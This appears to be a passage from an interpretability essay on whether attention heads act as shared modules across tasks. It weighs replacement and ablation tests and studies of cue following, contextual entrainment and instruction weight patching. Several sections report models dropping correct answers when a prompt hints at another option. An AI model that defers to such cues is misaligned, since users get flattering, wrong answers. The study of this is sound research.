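Suppose the induction heads in GPT-2 Medium passed the proposed test, so that ablating them hurt both tasks and a single rule restored both. This would mainly be evidence that the tasks reuse the same heads, which is one sense in which the heads could be a module. A module can also be a part where an operation is located, or a part that someone can change without disturbing the rest.

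### Location, reuse and independent change

An operation has a location if one identifiable part of the model performs it and no other part does. A successful replacement shows only that the head still works when its attention follows the rule and the rest of the model is intact. Other heads may be able to do the same job. To show that the operation is located in that head, an experimenter would also have to ablate the head, stop any backups from taking over, and check that the operation disappears from every task that needs it.

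Many behaviours would probably fail this check. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a cue such as "I think the answer is B". In three models, they reset the outputs of eight heads at the last position to their values on the same prompt without the cue. This reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers, while resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. Yet no single head was necessary. In four of five models, ablating the best of 40 to 50 heads reduced switching by at most one percentage point more than ablating a random head. A replacement test on any one of these heads would have almost no effect to restore, because ablating the head changes the behaviour so little.

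Preservation tests reuse more directly, because the experimenter applies the same rule to the same head in both tasks. It doesn't test independent change, since the aim is to keep the model's behaviour as it was. Testing independent change requires a rule that should produce a specific new answer. For example, if a head copies the answer, moving the rule's target one token to the right should make the model give the token after the usual answer. The change should appear in every task that uses the head, and performance on other tasks and ordinary text should stay the same.

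Gupta and colleagues report one result in favour of independent change and one against it. For the first, they compared versions of Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which had made the models more responsive to cues. When they gave each version the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, the effect of a suggested answer moved 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level, and answers to prompts without a cue stayed correct. Attention in those layers can therefore change how strongly a model follows a cue without harming its ordinary answers.

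In Gemma-2-2b, the intervention instead cut attention to the cue to a tenth of its normal strength (before renormalisation) in every layer. This removed 75% of the switching that wrong cues caused, but also 76% of the accuracy that correct cues added. The model seems to follow correct and wrong cues in much the same way, so this intervention can't suppress one effect without the other.

### The argument from preservation to a shared module

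The argument that a head which passes the test is a shared module has five steps:

1. Ablating the head damages both tasks.
2. The model can still do both tasks when one written rule replaces the head's attention.
3. The head therefore follows that rule in both tasks.
4. A head that follows the same rule in both tasks performs the same operation in both.
5. A part that performs the same operation in several tasks is a module.

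The experiment can establish the damage and the preservation directly. The remaining steps are inferences, and each has a rival explanation.

One rule may happen to fit two different computations on the prompts used. Suppose a head attends to the token after an earlier match in one task and to the first name in the text in the other. If nearly all the prompts in the second task put the first name straight after a match, the matching rule will pass the test on both tasks. Overall accuracy may not reveal the mistake. If the two rules choose different tokens on 15 of 500 prompts, the model could fail on all 15 and lose only three percentage points. The 95% interval for the loss would run from about 1.5 to 4.5 points, which is inside a five-point margin.

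The experimenter should therefore write extra prompts on which the plausible rules disagree, and score them separately. It also helps to record where the unaltered head attends on these prompts. If the head attends to the first name and the replacement rule puts attention elsewhere, the rule doesn't describe the head, however well the model performs with it.

A head that follows one attention rule in two tasks may not perform the same operation in both, because its value-output path can carry different information for each. For example, a previous-token head might copy several properties of the previous token at once. One task could depend on the token's identity and the other only on whether it was a number. Replacing the attention pattern leaves the learned value-output path unchanged, so it would preserve both tasks even though they use different information. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*,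 Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note a similar case within a single task, from Franco and colleagues' work on indirect object identification, where a head that copies names can carry entirely different signals for different sentence templates.

An experimenter can test for this by leaving the rule in place and removing one direction at a time from the head's output. If the unit vector $u$ represents the token's identity, the altered output is

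$$o' = o - (u \cdot o)\,u$$

If removing this direction ruins one task and leaves the other unharmed, the tasks rely on the same attention pattern but use different information from the head. Whether that counts as one operation depends on which version of the shared-head hypothesis is being tested. The result would support shared routing and count against shared content.

Finally, the head may supply general infrastructure. A head that gives each position information about what came before it could matter to almost everything a language model does. It might still be a module, like a function that thousands of programs call, but we would learn little about how two particular tasks are related from the fact that both need it. Li and Subramani's small specificity gaps for circuits made of whole components suggest that such parts are common.

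Gupta and colleagues found signs of infrastructure in an apparently dedicated path. In Gemma-2-2b, they identified four "reader" heads, which attend to the letter of the suggested option, and three "writer" heads. Resetting the three readers in earlier layers than the writers reversed 17 of 76 switched answers, but only 1 when the writers couldn't respond, so these readers seem to act through the writers. However, resetting three random heads from layers 13 to 18, which contain all the readers and writers, reversed 10 answers, and only 3 when the writers couldn't respond. The writers evidently pass on information from many heads, not just the readers.

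An experimenter can test how general a head is by applying its rule across a wide range of tasks that ablation damages. If the rule restores performance on nearly all of them, the head probably serves a general function that many tasks share. If it restores performance only on a recognisable subset, such as tasks that involve copying from a list, the result is evidence about what those tasks have in common.

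### Heads that follow more than one rule

A head can also matter to two tasks because it does something different in each. Kadem and Zheng cite Janiak and colleagues (2023), who studied a four-layer transformer with a polysemantic head, meaning a head that performs several functions depending on the context. Ablating such a head disrupts all its functions together, so ablation can show that the head is important without showing what it does in any one task.

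A single-rule replacement can separate the functions. Suppose a head attends to the matching opening bracket in computer code and to an earlier mention of a name in prose. (The example and its numbers are invented.) In both tasks, the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong one's by 3 in the original model and by 1 after ablation. The experimenter then inserts the bracket rule, which defaults to the first token when there are no brackets:

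| Task | Original | Ablated | Bracket rule | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| Prose | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.05 |

Ablating the head damaged both tasks equally, but replacing its attention with the rule preserves one task and breaks the other. With a worse default, the head might copy the wrong name in prose and push the recovery score below zero.

Most attention heads may be polysemantic, meaning they perform more than one task. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's output into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It examined the features associated with each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small and found only 14 heads that seemed to have a single role. It estimated that about 90% of the heads perform at least two tasks.

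That estimate depends on the criterion for calling two features unrelated. According to the study, it may have missed heads with a single role because it sampled too few features to show what they had in common. For example, copy suppression in head 10.7 could look like several roles in a small sample.

The study also checked head 10.2 without using the features. It built a dataset for each of two apparent roles of the head, then ablated each head in layer 10. Removing 10.2 raised the loss most on both datasets. This was presented as confirmation that the head has several roles, but in research on circuit reuse, the same result could count as evidence of a shared component. Inserting one rule into head 10.2 and scoring it on both datasets could distinguish between these interpretations, which ablation can't do.

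### Choosing heads on some tasks and testing them on others

Several recent studies selected components using one set of tasks and then intervened on those components in another set. None replaced a head's attention with a written rule, so they test shared importance more than shared routing. But they cover many more tasks than a typical replacement test, which covers two.

Gupta and colleagues used four kinds of cue: a user's suggested answer, a fake earlier answer from the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and a worked example with the wrong label. They ranked heads using three kinds and reset the top eight on prompts with the fourth. The table gives the share of switched answers that this reversed:

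| Cue left out of the selection | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | 90% | 75% |
| Fake earlier answer | 98% | 60% |
| Irrelevant fact | 81% | 69% |
| Wrong example | 93% | 69% |

Random heads reversed 1% to 6% on average. Each figure comes from only 32 to 40 switched answers, so the differences between cues are uncertain, but the gap from random heads is far too large to be chance. Whichever cue the researchers left out, the same two heads ranked highest in Llama and the same three in Gemma.

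The sharing is much weaker when the answer format changes. In Gemma-2-2b, resetting seven heads reversed 80% of the switches caused by a suggested answer in ordinary multiple choice, but only 20% when the model had to give the text of an option instead of its letter. On open trivia questions, it reversed 15.6%, compared with 1.3% to 7.1% for random sets of heads. Much of what the four cues share may therefore be specific to choosing a letter, which every prompt in the main experiment required.

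In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) varied the content of the task instead. A model that reads "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" becomes more likely to answer "Tokyo". This tendency to repeat irrelevant words from the context is called contextual entrainment. Zheng and Shi studied it in Llama-3.1-8B with 19 relations grouped into four families. The relations included those between countries and capitals, objects and colours, and parts and wholes.

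For each relation, and for mixtures of relations, they searched for 80 heads whose removal would make the model favour the right answer over the distractor. To score each set, they measured how much removing it raised the right answer's logit relative to the distractor's, and divided this by how much the distracting sentence had lowered it. A score of 1 means removing the heads cancelled the distraction.

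| Heads removed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Found on a mixture of all relations | 1.46 |
| Found on the relation being tested | 1.40 |
| Found on that relation's family | 1.31 |
| Found on the family, leaving out the heads from the full mixture | 0.96 |
| Rarely found in searches on single relations | 0.08 |

The heads from the full mixture worked at least as well on average as heads chosen for the relation itself. The two kinds of set shared about 33 of their 80 heads, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Removing the mixture heads did little harm to the model's ability to complete other relations without a distractor, while removing the relation-specific heads did more. This suggests that a search on one relation also picks up heads the model needs to answer ordinary questions about that relation.

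The sets are still partly specific to the relations they were found on. On a given relation, the set found on that relation scored 0.51 above the average of all single-relation sets. Sets from the same family scored 0.07 above the average, and sets from other families scored 0.05 below it. If these averages come from the same runs as the table, a set from an unrelated family would still score about 0.84, so most of the effect transfers, but the set found on the relation itself keeps a clear advantage.

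Zheng and Shi present their results as a correction to Niu and colleagues (2025), who had concluded that entrainment heads are largely specific to a task or relation. The observations are compatible, since both groups found different heads for different relations, but Zheng and Shi emphasise how well those heads work elsewhere. They have good evidence that a group of heads is shared, but much weaker evidence that any single head is. The top 20 heads from the full mixture scored only 0.21, less than the 0.30 for 20 relation-specific heads. Scores above 1 mean that removing 80 heads does more than cancel the distraction, so some of those heads may have a broader influence on the answer.

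### When different circuits do the same work

Finding different components for two tasks doesn't prove that the tasks use different operations. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by keeping the task the same and changing only how common the words were. Five Pythia models read a sequence of words, then part of the sequence again, and had to copy the word that came next the first time. The researchers extracted 75 circuits, using words from four frequency bands and a control mixture. Each circuit is a set of connections between components, a finer unit than whole heads.

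In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.37. Circuits from separate samples of the same band overlapped by only 0.39, so most of the difference between the bands' circuits was noise from the extraction rather than specialisation.

In the largest model, adding the connections found for only one band to a core of connections found for all five conditions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. The connections that seemed specific to one band were therefore about as useful on the others. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuits.

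As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and comparing the circuits also revealed the difference. So the method can find real specialisation, at least in small models. But their main result concerns only one copying task, so it can't show that different tasks share an operation.

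Evidence for task-specific parts is stronger when moving those parts has a specific effect. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. They copied the weights of one component $c$ from the trained version into the base model and measured how much of the trained model's internal response to an instruction appeared:

$$E(c) = \frac{F(\text{base with } c) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{trained}) - F(\text{base})}$$

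Here $F$ is the similarity between the model's internal state and a direction that represents the instruction, and the score is an average over prompts. The six instructions included avoiding commas, adding a title and writing in capitals.

All six instructions followed a similar sequence. Neurons in early layers introduced the instruction, attention heads in middle layers collected and passed on the information, and later neurons turned it into text. But the most important heads and neurons overlapped little between instructions. When Sun and colleagues transferred 2,000 early neurons chosen for one instruction, the transfer usually affected that instruction most and the others more weakly.

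This functional difference makes it harder to dismiss the limited overlap as extraction noise. The difference applies to neurons, however, and Sun and colleagues didn't run the same transfer test on heads. They also chose the six instructions because each had a direction that reliably affected the model, so the common sequence may not hold for instructions without one. Still, the results raise the possibility that two tasks can follow the same sequence with different components, much as GPT-2 XL uses different top heads for names and colours. A test of one head would miss this.

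The contrast with the cue experiments may come partly from the method. Resetting activations finds heads that carry information while the model is running, while copying weights finds components where training stored the ability to respond. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the two methods found different components even for the same instruction. The cue experiments also kept the questions and answer format the same, whereas the instructions required different kinds of output.

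According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found that the circuits for different string-editing operations had both shared and task-specific parts. String edits are useful for studying modularity because they can be done in sequence, such as reversing a string and then removing its first letter. If circuits are modules, combining the circuits for two edits should produce a circuit that can perform one after the other. Success would be stronger evidence of modularity than overlap, because it would show that the parts still work in a new combination.

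### General building blocks or too coarse a unit

Models may reuse heads because they learn a limited set of general operations and apply them to many tasks. The transfer results for cues and entrainment favour this view. So does the shared core in Pythia, which contained more previous-token heads than expected by chance in every model. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the core also included every head that the researchers classified as an induction head.

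*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) offers weaker evidence that the same heads can serve very different tasks. Bektursun froze six layers of Gemma 4 31B and trained a small interface around them to handle strings of bits. Removing head 27.28 did the most damage to both copying and binary addition, and this head also attended to matching words in English text. But the interface may have learned to route both tasks through a head that was already good at matching. The four heads Bektursun singled out also weren't enough for any task by themselves, and a newly trained version could still do associative recall (retrieving an item paired with a cue) with all four removed.

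The other interpretation is that heads appear in many circuits because they are too large a unit. A head with ten functions will matter to many tasks even if no two tasks use the same function. The estimate for GPT-2 Small supports this, and so does Li and Subramani's finding that circuits made of individual neurons were far more task-specific than circuits made of heads and whole MLP blocks.

Keeping whole components can also make a circuit look more complete than it is. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the selected connections in the shared core, accuracy ranged from 12% to 62% across the five models. When they kept every outgoing connection from the same components, accuracy rose to between 51% and 99%. A study that keeps or removes whole heads would miss this difference. But selecting individual connections didn't reveal separate operations for common and rare words, so using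 a smaller unit won't always make tasks look more distinct.

Both interpretations are probably right about some heads. To test which one fits a particular head, the experimenter can divide its query–key matrix into directions, as Franco and colleagues do, and disable them one at a time. If the same directions determine where the head attends in both tasks, and both tasks depend on the same parts of its output, the head is a good candidate for a building block. If some directions matter only for the first task and others only for the second, the head contains at least two smaller units, and the experimenter should replace those instead.
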